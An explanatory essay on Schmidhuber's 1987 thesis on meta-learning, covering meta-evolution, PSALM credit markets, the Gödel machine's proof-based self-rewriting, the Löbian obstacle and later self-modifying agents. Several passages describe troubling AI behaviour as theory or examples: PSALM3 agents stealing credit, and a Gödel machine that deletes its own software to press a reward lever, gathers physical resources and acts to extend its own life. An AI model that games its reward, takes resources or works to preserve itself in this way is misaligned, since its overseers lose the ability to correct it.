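# Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis on learning how to learn

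## What the 1987 thesis proposed and what it showed

*Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* is the diploma thesis (roughly equivalent to a master's thesis) of the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He wrote the 62-page thesis, dated 14 May 1987, in English at the Technical University of Munich. Its subtitle is *On Learning How to Learn: The Meta-Meta-Meta... Hook*, and its subject is now called meta-learning, which means improving how a system learns and not only what it has learned. Schmidhuber proposed two designs for machines that would improve how they learn, then improve how they make those improvements, and so on, with no fixed number of levels. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) recalls that he drew a robot bootstrapping itself for the cover.

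A learning algorithm uses experience to improve performance. A spam filter, for example, might give every word a weight and shift the weights a little whenever it misjudges a message. The rule for shifting the weights stays the same, because a programmer wrote it and the filter has no access to it. If the filter learns too slowly, the programmer may rewrite the rule. A program that did this instead of the programmer would be a meta-level, a level of the system that changes the level below it, and a meta-meta-level would change that program in turn. The process is called recursive self-improvement when such changes also make the system better at finding further changes.

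True meta-learning, for Schmidhuber, requires a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, one that can express any computation, and the language must include instructions that change the algorithm's own code. He does not count adjusting a few settings, such as how often an evolutionary algorithm mutates its candidates, as true meta-learning.

EURISKO, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had already gone some way towards this. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and could also revise them. Lenat reported in 1983 that it had discovered some heuristics for discovering heuristics. In the thesis abstract, Schmidhuber names EURISKO and another program, CYRANO, as one source of his ideas, and work on neural networks, associative networks and genetic algorithms as the other. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn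 Learning Strategies*, objects that in earlier attempts of this sort the system could not change essential parts of its own behaviour, or had no convincing way of telling which changes deserved credit for a success, or both. The thesis turned out to have the same problem with credit. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a later paper, he calls Lenat's program "human-assisted".

### The argument for more than one level

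In the abstract of his thesis, Schmidhuber argues that no small set of algorithms captures learning. A learner needs a great many strategies, each suited to some context and drawing on what the learner already knows. These strategies, and the conditions that should trigger them, are too rich and complex to write out in full. "The obvious escape", he writes, is to let the system learn the methods of learning too.

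Every problem then becomes at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. But improving strategies is itself a problem, so the same step applies again, and Schmidhuber declines to stop at the first meta-level. Since nobody can write an endless stack of levels by hand, he proposes to feed some initial strategies back onto themselves, so that more complicated and better suited ones can evolve. This puts two demands on the system. It must start with a representation of itself that lets it inspect and manipulate all its relevant parts. And it must be under some evolutionary pressure, or else there is no reason why the changes it makes to itself should suit the world it operates in. (Schmidhuber connects this pressure with the psychologist Jean Piaget's model of equilibration, on which a child's ways of thinking adjust until they fit experience.)

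The abstract gives no reason for its opening claim, but Schmidhuber supplied one in the 1994 report. Suppose a learner must infer a relation between bit strings from a training set and then predict a test set. Most such relations have no pattern, so the shortest program that prints the test set is about as long as the test set itself, even if the program can consult the training set. Averaged over all possible tasks, then, no learner can expect to generalise. Learners succeed in practice because the problems people care about are unusually regular, and because every learning algorithm exploits regularities of some particular kind. A different kind of regularity may call for a different algorithm.

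This supports the thesis, but it also applies to the meta-level, which is itself a learner. The meta-level finds strategies that worked on past problems and applies them to later ones, which helps only if the past and later problems have something in common. So going from "no fixed strategy is good everywhere" to "let the system find its own" requires an extra assumption about the world, one acknowledged in the 1994 report's discussion of exploiting "benign" environments.

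The regress is the weaker part of the argument. One can always add another level, but the benefit may not justify the resources it uses. Schmidhuber writes that feeding strategies back onto themselves "seems" to be the only approach, but the abstract contains no argument against the obvious alternative of building one good meta-level and leaving it fixed. Whether that alternative is worse depends on the resources each added level needs, which depend on the mechanism.

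### Meta-evolution

The first of the two designs grew out of a student project, which Schmidhuber later dated to 1986. In *Der genetische Algorithmus*, Dickmanns, Schmidhuber and Winklhofer (1987) implemented a genetic algorithm in the logic programming language Prolog. They used it to evolve Prolog programs of variable length for simple tasks, a technique now called genetic programming. The computer starts with a population of more or less random programs, runs and scores each one, and discards the worst. It makes new programs from the best by mutation, which changes a piece of one program at random, or recombination, which joins pieces of two. Then it repeats the cycle.

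Mutation and recombination of this kind are blind. An operator that replaces a random symbol will mostly produce broken programs, and it will go on doing so in the thousandth generation just as it did in the first, because nothing in the cycle acts on the operator. Schmidhuber recalls that he soon wanted to improve on these "trivial" strategies. An operator is a program too, however: it takes programs in and gives programs out. So genetic programming can search for operators in the same way as it searches for anything else. He called the resulting scheme meta-evolution, and it works roughly like this:

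1. Keep a pool of programs for the task. Run each one and score it.
2. Keep a pool of operators above it, each of which turns task programs into new task programs. Score an operator by how well the task programs do.
3. Keep another pool above that, whose members turn operators into new operators. Score them by how well the operators do.
4. Go on adding pools on top in the same way.

The scoring rule is recursive. Let f₀(p) be the score of program p at the task. For a program m in pool k+1, one simple choice for its score fₖ₊₁(m) is the average of fₖ(m(p)) over the programs p in pool k on which m has worked. Schmidhuber's 1994 description specifies only that the higher programs earn their reward from performance lower down. All scores therefore depend ultimately on f₀, and even a program four levels up earns its score only through its indirect effect on how some Prolog program does at its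 task.

However high the stack grows, it always has a top, and only an operator from outside the pools can vary the programs there. This operator is presumably the same blind kind used at the start. Meta-evolution therefore moves the hand-written part of the learner upwards but does not remove it. A crude operator at the top may do little harm if the programs below it have become good enough. But the harm has to shrink from level to level, and the scheme does not guarantee that it will.

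Each meta-level also multiplies the computation required. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that judging one operator takes a whole run of evolution in the pool below, or 10,000 program evaluations. A pool of 50 operators that evolves for 20 generations needs 1,000 such judgements, or 10 million evaluations. A second meta-level of the same size needs 1,000 judgements of 10 million evaluations each, or 10 billion in total. In general, k levels above the task pool require 10,000 × 1,000ᵏ evaluations. On a machine that scores 1,000 programs a second, plain genetic programming would finish in ten seconds. One meta-level would take under three hours, two would take nearly four months, and three would take more than 300 years.

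Schmidhuber estimates that computation was 100,000 times cheaper in 2020 than during his experiments in the 1990s. With the numbers above, that gain is enough for one more level but not two.

Meta-evolution could take less computation if each operator were scored on its immediate offspring instead of a full run, and if all the pools evolved side by side. But a quick score can reward the wrong operators. One that returns slight variations of the best program so far will score well for a generation or two, while the pool fills up with near-copies, leaving selection less and less variation to act on. *Meta-Genetic Programming*, a later test of evolved operators, requires the operators' language to preserve variation in the population below.

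It is doubtful that Schmidhuber ran meta-evolution in 1987, and the safest reading is that it was only a design. In the 2020 summary he writes that the thesis "applied" genetic programming to itself, which suggests that he ran it. But in the 1994 report he calls it an algorithmic scheme, and *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes it as an algorithm designed to learn better strategies. He reports no results with any of these descriptions, and the thesis abstract links the trials only to his other proposal.

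### Bucket brigades and PSALMs

Schmidhuber also came to see stacking explicit levels as "unnatural". He wanted a language in which a program that changes programs is the same kind of thing as the programs it changes, so that all the meta-levels collapse into one. He called such systems self-referential associating learning mechanisms, or SALMs, and his prototypes of them PSALMs. The prototypes take up pages 23 to 51, almost half of the thesis.

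PSALMs build on the bucket brigade, which the American computer scientist John Holland devised for systems of simple rules. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes it briefly. Each rule has a condition, an action and a strength, which is a number that works like money. At every step, the rules whose conditions hold bid in proportion to their strength. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it and set up its opportunity. When the system does something useful, an external critic adds reward to the strength of the rules active at that moment. When a rule runs out of money, a new rule with some starting capital replaces it.

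The scheme is meant to pass reward back to early steps that were necessary but earned nothing directly. Suppose three rules have to act in order: A turns left at a junction, B opens a door, and C picks up food. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. C receives a reward of 50 for the food. A has no predecessor, so its bid leaves the system.

| After round | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
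| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 340 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 | 380 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 | 420 |

Only C gains in round 1. In round 2, C's bid rises to 14, so B receives 14 after paying 10. In round 3, B bids 10.4, so A gains 0.4. A has begun to profit from the reward without receiving it directly. If the rounds continue, all three strengths approach 500, a strength at which each rule bids 50, the value of the food. Kwee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran a related market system in a toy maze, where all the bids settled at 100, the reward for reaching the goal.

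Holland's scheme did not live up to this on harder problems. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), who worked on their own market-based learner, judge that systems of this type never succeeded in chaining modules together to solve interesting problems. One known defect is that the system can create money that no rule has earned. In the table, the total rises by 40 a round, because 50 comes in as reward and 10 goes out as A's bid. Replacing a bankrupt rule with a new one that starts with 100 newly created units adds as much money as two and a half successful rounds, although the system has achieved nothing. With enough new rules, bids rise everywhere and stop reflecting what an action is worth.

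Schmidhuber ruled this out by having the total amount of credit in a PSALM change only through outside reward and consumption. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) lists this among the improvements on Holland's scheme, along with letting the competing rules, which Schmidhuber called agents, determine their own bids.

In Holland's scheme, the programmer fixes who pays whom. A PSALM is self-referential because its agents can construct, connect and modify other agents, and can transfer credit. The system can therefore learn how to distribute credit, just as it learns its other behaviour. Suppose C acquires a further action: on receiving the reward, it passes 5 units straight to A. A then profits in round 1 instead of round 3. If this saves A from bankruptcy while the chain is still forming, C keeps collecting rewards that would otherwise have stopped, and so recovers the 5 units.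 In meta-evolution, an agent that modified C's payments would be one level above C, and an agent that modified that agent would be higher still. In a PSALM, all these agents use the same currency and trade in the same market. Kwee and colleagues add that the representation was Turing complete, so the agents could in principle express any learning procedure.

An agent that can move credit can also take credit it did nothing to earn. According to Kwee and colleagues, PSALM3, the last of the prototypes, did not strictly protect the property of individual agents, so an agent could steal money and spend it on actions that were of no use to the system as a whole. Conserving the total amount of money does not prevent this. If an agent steals 50 units from C, the total stays the same, but C's next bid, which B depends on for its income, shrinks by 5.

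### The trials

Schmidhuber implemented a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, put it under pressure to organise itself, and obtained what he calls in the abstract "a few empirical results".

Schmidhuber claims very little for his results. He says they are not suited to showing concrete cases of self-reference, which is a large gap in a thesis about self-referential learning. A language can allow programs that inspect and rewrite the system they belong to, even if selection never finds one that does so usefully. He calls what is missing "semantic self-reference", by which he seems to mean that a system makes meaningful use of its ability to refer to itself, rather than merely having it.

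Schmidhuber's explanation was that the machines available to him clearly lacked the capacity to make semantic self-reference likely to appear through PSALM within a reasonable time. He concluded that the work had an "inspiring character" and was not a practical guide to universal learning.

The hardware explanation may be right, but it is compatible with almost any negative result on a small computer. Schmidhuber gave a different explanation in 1994, writing that the thesis's self-referential systems had no convincing global strategy for assigning credit. If the machines were merely too small, the same design should sooner or later produce useful self-reference on a bigger one, but if the problem was credit assignment, a bigger machine would run the same faulty market faster and the theft would continue. The loophole in PSALM3 favours the second explanation, since it is a fault in the market's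 rules that more computing power would not fix.

A repair would need a way to judge changes to how the system learns, including changes that help only by making later improvements possible. Schmidhuber tried to do this in the 1990s with running statistics on reward. In his 2003 design, the Gödel machine, he replaced the statistics with a requirement to prove that a change would be beneficial.

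## The Gödel machine: self-improvement by proof

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. Schmidhuber introduced the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which he revised until 2006. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a mathematical formula that refers to itself and is true only if it has no proof.

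Schmidhuber wants proofs because the machine has only one life. To measure a program's lifetime reward by trial, the machine would have to run it until the end, leaving no time to use the result. A proof can show which of two programs will do better without running either.

### The design

The machine runs for T time steps, and its memory at each step is a string of bits, s. Its initial program p has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a new program, called switchprog, and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

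"Worthwhile" has an exact meaning. In the standard version, the utility of a situation is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + ... + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, Env is the state of the environment, and E is the expected value. Any other goal that can be stated formally also works, such as the reward in the worst case. Time spent searching for proofs counts against the machine's utility.

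To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, which the programmer supplies:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the value of each input. One of Schmidhuber's examples adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms contain whatever the programmer knows about how the world reacts. This may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions.
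- Initial state axioms describe the memory at the start, including the program p itself.
- Utility axioms define u.

The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability theory. The program p can contain a full description of itself without circularity because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The proof searcher runs short programs that generate proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One appends an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, and a third records the contents of part of the memory as a fact, which lets the machine use what it has observed. The instructions can add only valid lines, so the machine does not need to check whether a finished proof is valid.

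A further instruction checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has this form:

u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. The left side is the utility of running switchprog at time t₁, and the right side is the utility of continuing to run p, which would keep searching for other programs. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If there is still time before t₁, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to switchprog. The new program may then overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms, but not the memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

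Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only has to work out which option has the higher utility, not the exact utility of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a trillion steps left, that the subroutine would use 400 billion of them, and that installing the faster version takes a million. The rewrite then frees almost 200 billion steps. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that such a gain outweighs the steps spent on installation, whatever the exact utilities are.

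### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to show that a machine that accepts the first provable improvement does not greedily take a small gain and miss a larger one it would have found later. The theorem assumes that the utility function is formalised and the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, if the machine switches to a program after proving the target theorem, starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

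The proof compares the machine's two options at t₁, which are to switch or to keep searching. The value of continued searching already includes every program that the searcher would later find and adopt. So if waiting for one of them were better, the inequality in the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

Suppose a first rewrite would add 10 units of reward but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise soon find a rewrite worth 50. Waiting is then worth more than switching, so the first rewrite fails the test. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, the machine could still find the second one, and the first could pass.

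"Globally optimal" therefore means better than anything this searcher would find later, not the best of all possible programs. The proof also depends on the axioms being true, and consistent axioms can be false. If an axiom guarantees that a lever will give reward forever, the machine may prove that it should turn itself into a program that only presses the lever. If the lever breaks after a week, the new program cannot respond. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly objects that logical certainty is an illusion here, since a proof-based agent must assume a prior distribution over environments.

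### One level in place of a ladder

Schmidhuber compares the Gödel machine with the two proposals in his thesis, which he now calls "Meta-Genetic Programming" (meta-evolution) and "metalearning economies" (the PSALMs). He says that both, like Lenat's program, share the drawbacks of his success-story algorithm from the 1990s, which measures how useful self-changes have been but does not necessarily favour provably optimal ones. He repeats this criticism in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009). He adds that any of the older methods could supply the Gödel machine's initial policy. The 2003 paper reports no experiments, so his criticism concerns guarantees rather than performance.

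In the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber writes, "all meta-levels are automatically collapsed into one", so it does not need the thesis's endless series of them. The levels collapse because u counts all reward until the end of the machine's life, including any the new code gains by later improving itself or the way it improves itself. If a rewrite brings in more reward today but impairs later improvement, that loss is counted on its side of the inequality, and a rewrite that lowers reward for a while can still pass if it makes the machine much better at finding further changes.

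This is the global rule for assigning credit that the thesis lacked. A Gödel machine evaluates every change directly by u, so unlike a PSALM, it has no intermediate currency to steal.

The Gödel machine also addresses a limit of meta-evolution, in which nothing in the system could improve the top-level operator. A programmer writes the Gödel machine's first proof searcher too, but the machine can replace it. The machine can also change its axioms and utility function, though it uses the old versions to decide whether to adopt the new ones.

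But a single proof must then cover everything that the ladder divided among many levels, including how future proof searchers will act on proofs that the present machine has never encountered.

### What happens to the machine's goals

Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function. The 2009 paper explicitly applies the same condition to axioms, which the machine may change only if the old axioms show that the change is useful.

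*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. The target theorem meets both requirements, but this protects whatever utility function the programmer wrote, including a bad one.

Some of Schmidhuber's examples show how far a machine might go to maximise its utility. In what he calls "uninteresting environments", it gets the most reward by repeating one action as quickly as possible, and it may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In another example, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends the first ten building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. If it gets no reward in those years and reward afterwards grows in proportion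 to computing speed, the new hardware has to be only about 11 per cent faster to make up for the lost reward. The utility function also takes account of actions that would extend the machine's life.

### Improvements without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine may therefore ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but thinks it should not worry anyone, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

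That reply overlooks changes that people adopt on evidence, without proof. A programmer may keep a new learning rule because it did better on a thousand tasks, with no proof that it will go on doing better. Schmidhuber can give a stronger answer, that the machine can use evidence too. It can record test results as facts and use probability theory to prove that a rewrite raises *expected* reward. However, what it can infer about the next task from a thousand successes depends on the environment axioms, which the programmer must supply in advance.

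Even where a proof exists, the machine has to find it. The initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of time equal to its prior probability, and longer programs have lower probabilities. If a program has probability P and needs f steps to produce its proof, the search takes roughly f/P steps. Suppose the language has 16 equally likely instructions and the right program runs for 1,000 steps. A computer that executes a billion steps a second needs about two weeks to find the proof if that program is ten instructions long, and more than 30,000 years if it is 15 instructions long.

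Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in order of complexity, meaning optimal if one ignores constant factors such as 1/P. Such constants can be huge, and his main criticism of the closest earlier designs, by Marcus Hutter, is that their fixed proof searchers cannot remove slowdowns that typically exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could remove such a slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but it must find the first proof at the original speed. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems a programmer should add as axioms so that the searcher does not have to start from scratch.

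He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, if the fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30, a machine might prove that it should leave now and work out the route later.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is much less hopeful. It attributes the recent success of AI to the move from logic to statistical learning, and concludes that logical certainty brings "a degree of inefficiency that prevents intelligent behavior". Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and large language models is a reason to reconsider self-modifying systems that must supply a proof for each change. Statistical learning and proof are compatible, because the optimality theorem holds for whatever proof searcher the machine starts with. A statistical model could propose the proofs, and a simple checker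 could reject any that are invalid.

### Trusting a successor

The most serious difficulty would remain even with a faster searcher, and it already affects the example of the doubled subroutine. If the machine uses its 200 billion spare steps for more proof search, it will find and carry out rewrites that the old version would never have reached. A natural way to show that this is a benefit is to argue that the successor acts only on proved theorems, that proved theorems are true, and that the extra rewrites will therefore help. The second step is a claim about the machine's own axioms, and a result by the logician Martin Löb prevents the machine from proving it.

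Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of this kind can prove "if φ has a proof in this system, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. A system that could prove that implication for every φ could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied the consequences for agents that build successors very similar to themselves, and the problem became known as the Löbian obstacle.

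In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, analyzed a design close to the Gödel machine. Their agent takes a default action unless an untrusted component supplies an alternative with a valid proof that it is at least as good. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

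Now suppose the alternative is to become a successor of the same design. The agent has to repeat the argument about its successor, using only its own axioms. It can prove that the successor will either take its default action or have a proof that something else is at least as good. To finish the argument, the agent must also be able to conclude that what the successor has proved is true. If both use the same axioms, those axioms cannot justify this step unless they are inconsistent. An agent with consistent axioms therefore cannot approve the successor, however harmless the change.

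Too much trust can also cause a failure that is easy to explain without formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Both outcomes satisfy the goal, so it waits. The next version reasons the same way, as does every version after it, so nobody ever presses the button.

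Gödel machines face a further problem, because the alternative to switching is to continue as a Gödel machine. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and might happen to find a proof that led it to the best possible behaviour. Because the machine cannot rule this out, Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can never prove that an action is strictly better than continuing as it is.

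There seem to be exceptions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, and the machine's long start-up phase earns none. No later program could earn more than pressing the lever does, and each step of delay means one fewer press, so the machine can prove, without relying on any future proof, that it should start pressing. The doubled subroutine may also be acceptable if the saved time goes to the problem solver and not to further proofs. But the obstacle threatens rewrites whose benefits come through later rewrites, and recursive self-improvement depends on these.

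Schmidhuber's published answers predate this criticism. Asked what stops later self-changes from being destructive, he replies that the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful for all the later ones. This explains why a destructive change would fail the test, but it gives no reason to think that a good one could pass. He also notes that a probabilistic version avoids some consistency problems, since an event that contradicts a merely probable prediction does not contradict the axioms. This helps the machine handle unexpected events, but it does not settle whether the machine should trust its successor's proofs.

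Others have looked for ways around the obstacle. The simplest is to give each successor weaker axioms, which its predecessor can prove sound. Fallenstein and Soares describe a stack of such systems in which an agent that starts at level 7 can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. A more promising construction has no last level, but it covers only statements of the form "at every time, X holds", where a computer can check each case. With a suitably discounted utility function, the target theorem fits this form. Fallenstein and Soares still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, but the Gödel machine's main attraction is that it can rewrite any part.

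*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two weaker logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Using probability does not solve the problem by itself, since Fallenstein and Soares point to a probabilistic system that has almost the same button problem.

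### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addressed how to build a Gödel machine in practice. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described the state of the work in an interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had written a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can inspect and change itself. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances a second to examine itself.

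Sleight's design also had to avoid an endless regress. Some older reflective languages use a tower of interpreters, in which one interpreter runs the program, a second runs the first, and so on, but any real implementation must stop at a top interpreter that the program cannot inspect. Steunebrink instead used a single interpreter with a stack of saved states, and called the result a "reflective bungalow".

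He considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the proving half was less advanced. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside the system could reason about them, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle code that was running while they analysed it and that contained the prover itself. He reported no case in which the machine had proved a rewrite useful and carried it out.

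Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for a superior intelligence to emerge. He thought people might have to raise such systems through tests and corrections, much as they raise children. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents a later system that drops the requirement of proof and instead scores each new version of itself by how well it does on tasks.

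## Experiments with learners that change themselves

Schmidhuber's own trials in 1987 produced no concrete example of a system that usefully changed how it learns. Researchers have since built many systems that change themselves and get better at their tasks. This improvement alone is limited evidence for the thesis, because ordinary learners get better at their tasks too. To show that a system has learned how to learn, researchers have to compare it with a similar system whose way of learning stays the same.

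### Evolved operators

Bruce Edmonds, of Manchester Metropolitan University, made such a comparison in *Meta-Genetic Programming*, using a form of meta-evolution with one evolving meta-level. At the bottom, 600 programs tried to solve the 4-bit parity problem, telling whether the number of 1s among four input bits is even. A program scored a point for each of the 16 possible inputs it got right, less a small penalty for the depth of its code. Above the programs, 200 operators made new programs by cutting up and rejoining old ones. At the top, ten fixed operators that Edmonds had written varied those 200 operators.

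Early trials failed because the operators destroyed the variety among the programs. To find out why, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to 10,000 programs for an easier, 3-bit problem. The average score rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, while the standard deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Operators that worked like ordinary recombination made programs about 2 per cent worse on average, but they preserved variety, so an occasional program could still be much better. Edmonds therefore removed from the operators' language the instructions that most reduced variety. He also had to penalise operators that merely copied programs, which would otherwise have taken over because most operators that changed programs made them slightly worse.

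In the best of six runs, the revised method found a perfect program after 28,800 evaluations, compared with 55,800 in the best of six runs of ordinary genetic programming. The first count covers 36 generations of 600 programs and 200 operators, and the second covers 93 generations of 600 programs. The revised method also took less time, at 1,050 minutes compared with 2,380.

Comparing the best of six runs shows how well a method can perform, but not how well it usually does. Suppose one method always needs 60,000 evaluations, while another has a one-in-six chance of succeeding in 30,000 on each run and otherwise fails. The unreliable method would win about two comparisons in three. Edmonds calls the runs he shows typical, which makes such an extreme case less likely, but he gives no averages. The two methods also selected parents by different rules, so the evolved operators may not explain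 all of the improvement.

The method was brittle as well. Its programs kept growing deeper, and when Edmonds capped their depth at 14, progress stopped as soon as they reached the cap. He expected more levels of operators to make the brittleness worse. This suggests that the thesis's endless stack of levels would work poorly, although one small problem is weak evidence.

### The success-story algorithm

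By January 1995, when he revised his report on learning strategies, Schmidhuber had turned away from genetic programming. He still objected to its blind operators, and he added that earlier learning systems relied on exactly repeatable trials and did not count learning time in the score. Meta-evolution addresses the blind operators but makes the other two problems worse, because judging one operator takes many runs from the same starting point, which a robot with only one life cannot make.

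His alternative was a self-modifying policy, a program that chooses a system's actions and can also rewrite itself. The program in the 1995 report is a row of cells, each with a probability for every possible instruction. All instructions start equally likely, so the system behaves at random at first. Some instructions act on the environment, some do arithmetic, and two raise or lower the probabilities in any cell. The system can therefore change when and how it will use those two instructions in future, so it has no boundary between learning and meta-learning.

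Schmidhuber then needed a rule for deciding which changes to keep. His success-story algorithm sets a checkpoint before each batch of self-changes and saves the old probabilities. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the checkpoints whose changes still stand. The algorithm requires that

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < ...

The learner must have gained reward faster since each checkpoint than since the one before it. Otherwise, the algorithm undoes the latest batch of changes and checks again.

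Suppose the total reward is 30 at a checkpoint at time 400, 78 at another checkpoint at time 800, and 100 at time 1,000.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| Time 400 | 70 | 600 | 0.117 |
| Time 800 | 22 | 200 | 0.110 |

The rate since time 800 is higher than the lifetime average but not higher than the rate since time 400, so the algorithm undoes the changes made since time 800. It keeps the earlier batch because the rate since time 400, 0.117, is higher than the lifetime average, 0.100.

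Each batch of changes gets credit for everything that happens after it. If the changes made at time 400 only make later changes more productive, the rewards from those later changes still raise the reward rate since time 400. The thesis's market had no reliable way to assign such credit. Steps spent computing self-changes count as time too, so a system that spends too long modifying itself lowers its own rate. It can delay the test by not ending a batch, but the time spent delaying also counts.

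The rule's weakness is that it infers causes from the order of events. If the environment happens to give more reward just after a harmful change, the change may survive. Schmidhuber accepts this as unavoidable for a system that learns from a single life, but notes that the system can still reverse a harmful change with a later one. The system cannot change the success-story algorithm itself, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite even the part that evaluates its rewrites.

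*Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, a set of slides by Schmidhuber, summarises a 1997 experiment with this method. Two agents had to reach the south-east of an environment with two doors and two keys. The first to arrive received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. The number of steps per trial fell from about 300,000 to 5,000.

The slides credit the whole gain to "recursive self-modifications". This must be true in one sense, because such a system has no other way to learn. But the 60-fold drop in steps shows only that the agents became much better at the task, which doesn't establish that they became better at learning. To test that, one would have to stop the agents from changing how they modify themselves, let them change the rest of their behaviour, and see whether they improved more slowly.

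### Networks that change their own weights

Schmidhuber also applied the idea to neural networks. A neural network has a number, called a weight, on each of its connections, and a fixed algorithm normally adjusts these weights during training. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a network that can adjust its own weights. Each connection has a binary address. Some of the network's outputs select an address and change the weight there, while special inputs supply the network with its errors and let it read its weights. Twenty output units can address a million connections, including the ones that control the addressing.

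A fixed algorithm still has to find starting weights from which the network's changes to itself reduce its errors. Schmidhuber thought some fixed part was unavoidable, because the system must not be able to change the rule that favors better results. The method also took a lot of computation, since doubling the number of connections more than quadruples the work at each step. He reported no experiments, and in a companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (1993), he called the design a "thought experiment".

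Some later networks did learn to learn in practice. Schmidhuber credits his former student Sepp Hochreiter with a 2001 network that learned its own learning algorithm for quadratic functions, one faster than backpropagation, the standard training method. More recently, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Metz and colleagues developed an optimizer in 2021 that takes part in its own training. (An optimizer is the program that adjusts a network's weights.)

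### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Large language models gave researchers a much better source of changes than random instructions. A coding agent is a program that calls a language model and gives it tools for reading, writing and running code. The agent can also use these tools on its own code.

The Darwin Gödel machine starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

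After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on part of SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to edit specific passages instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

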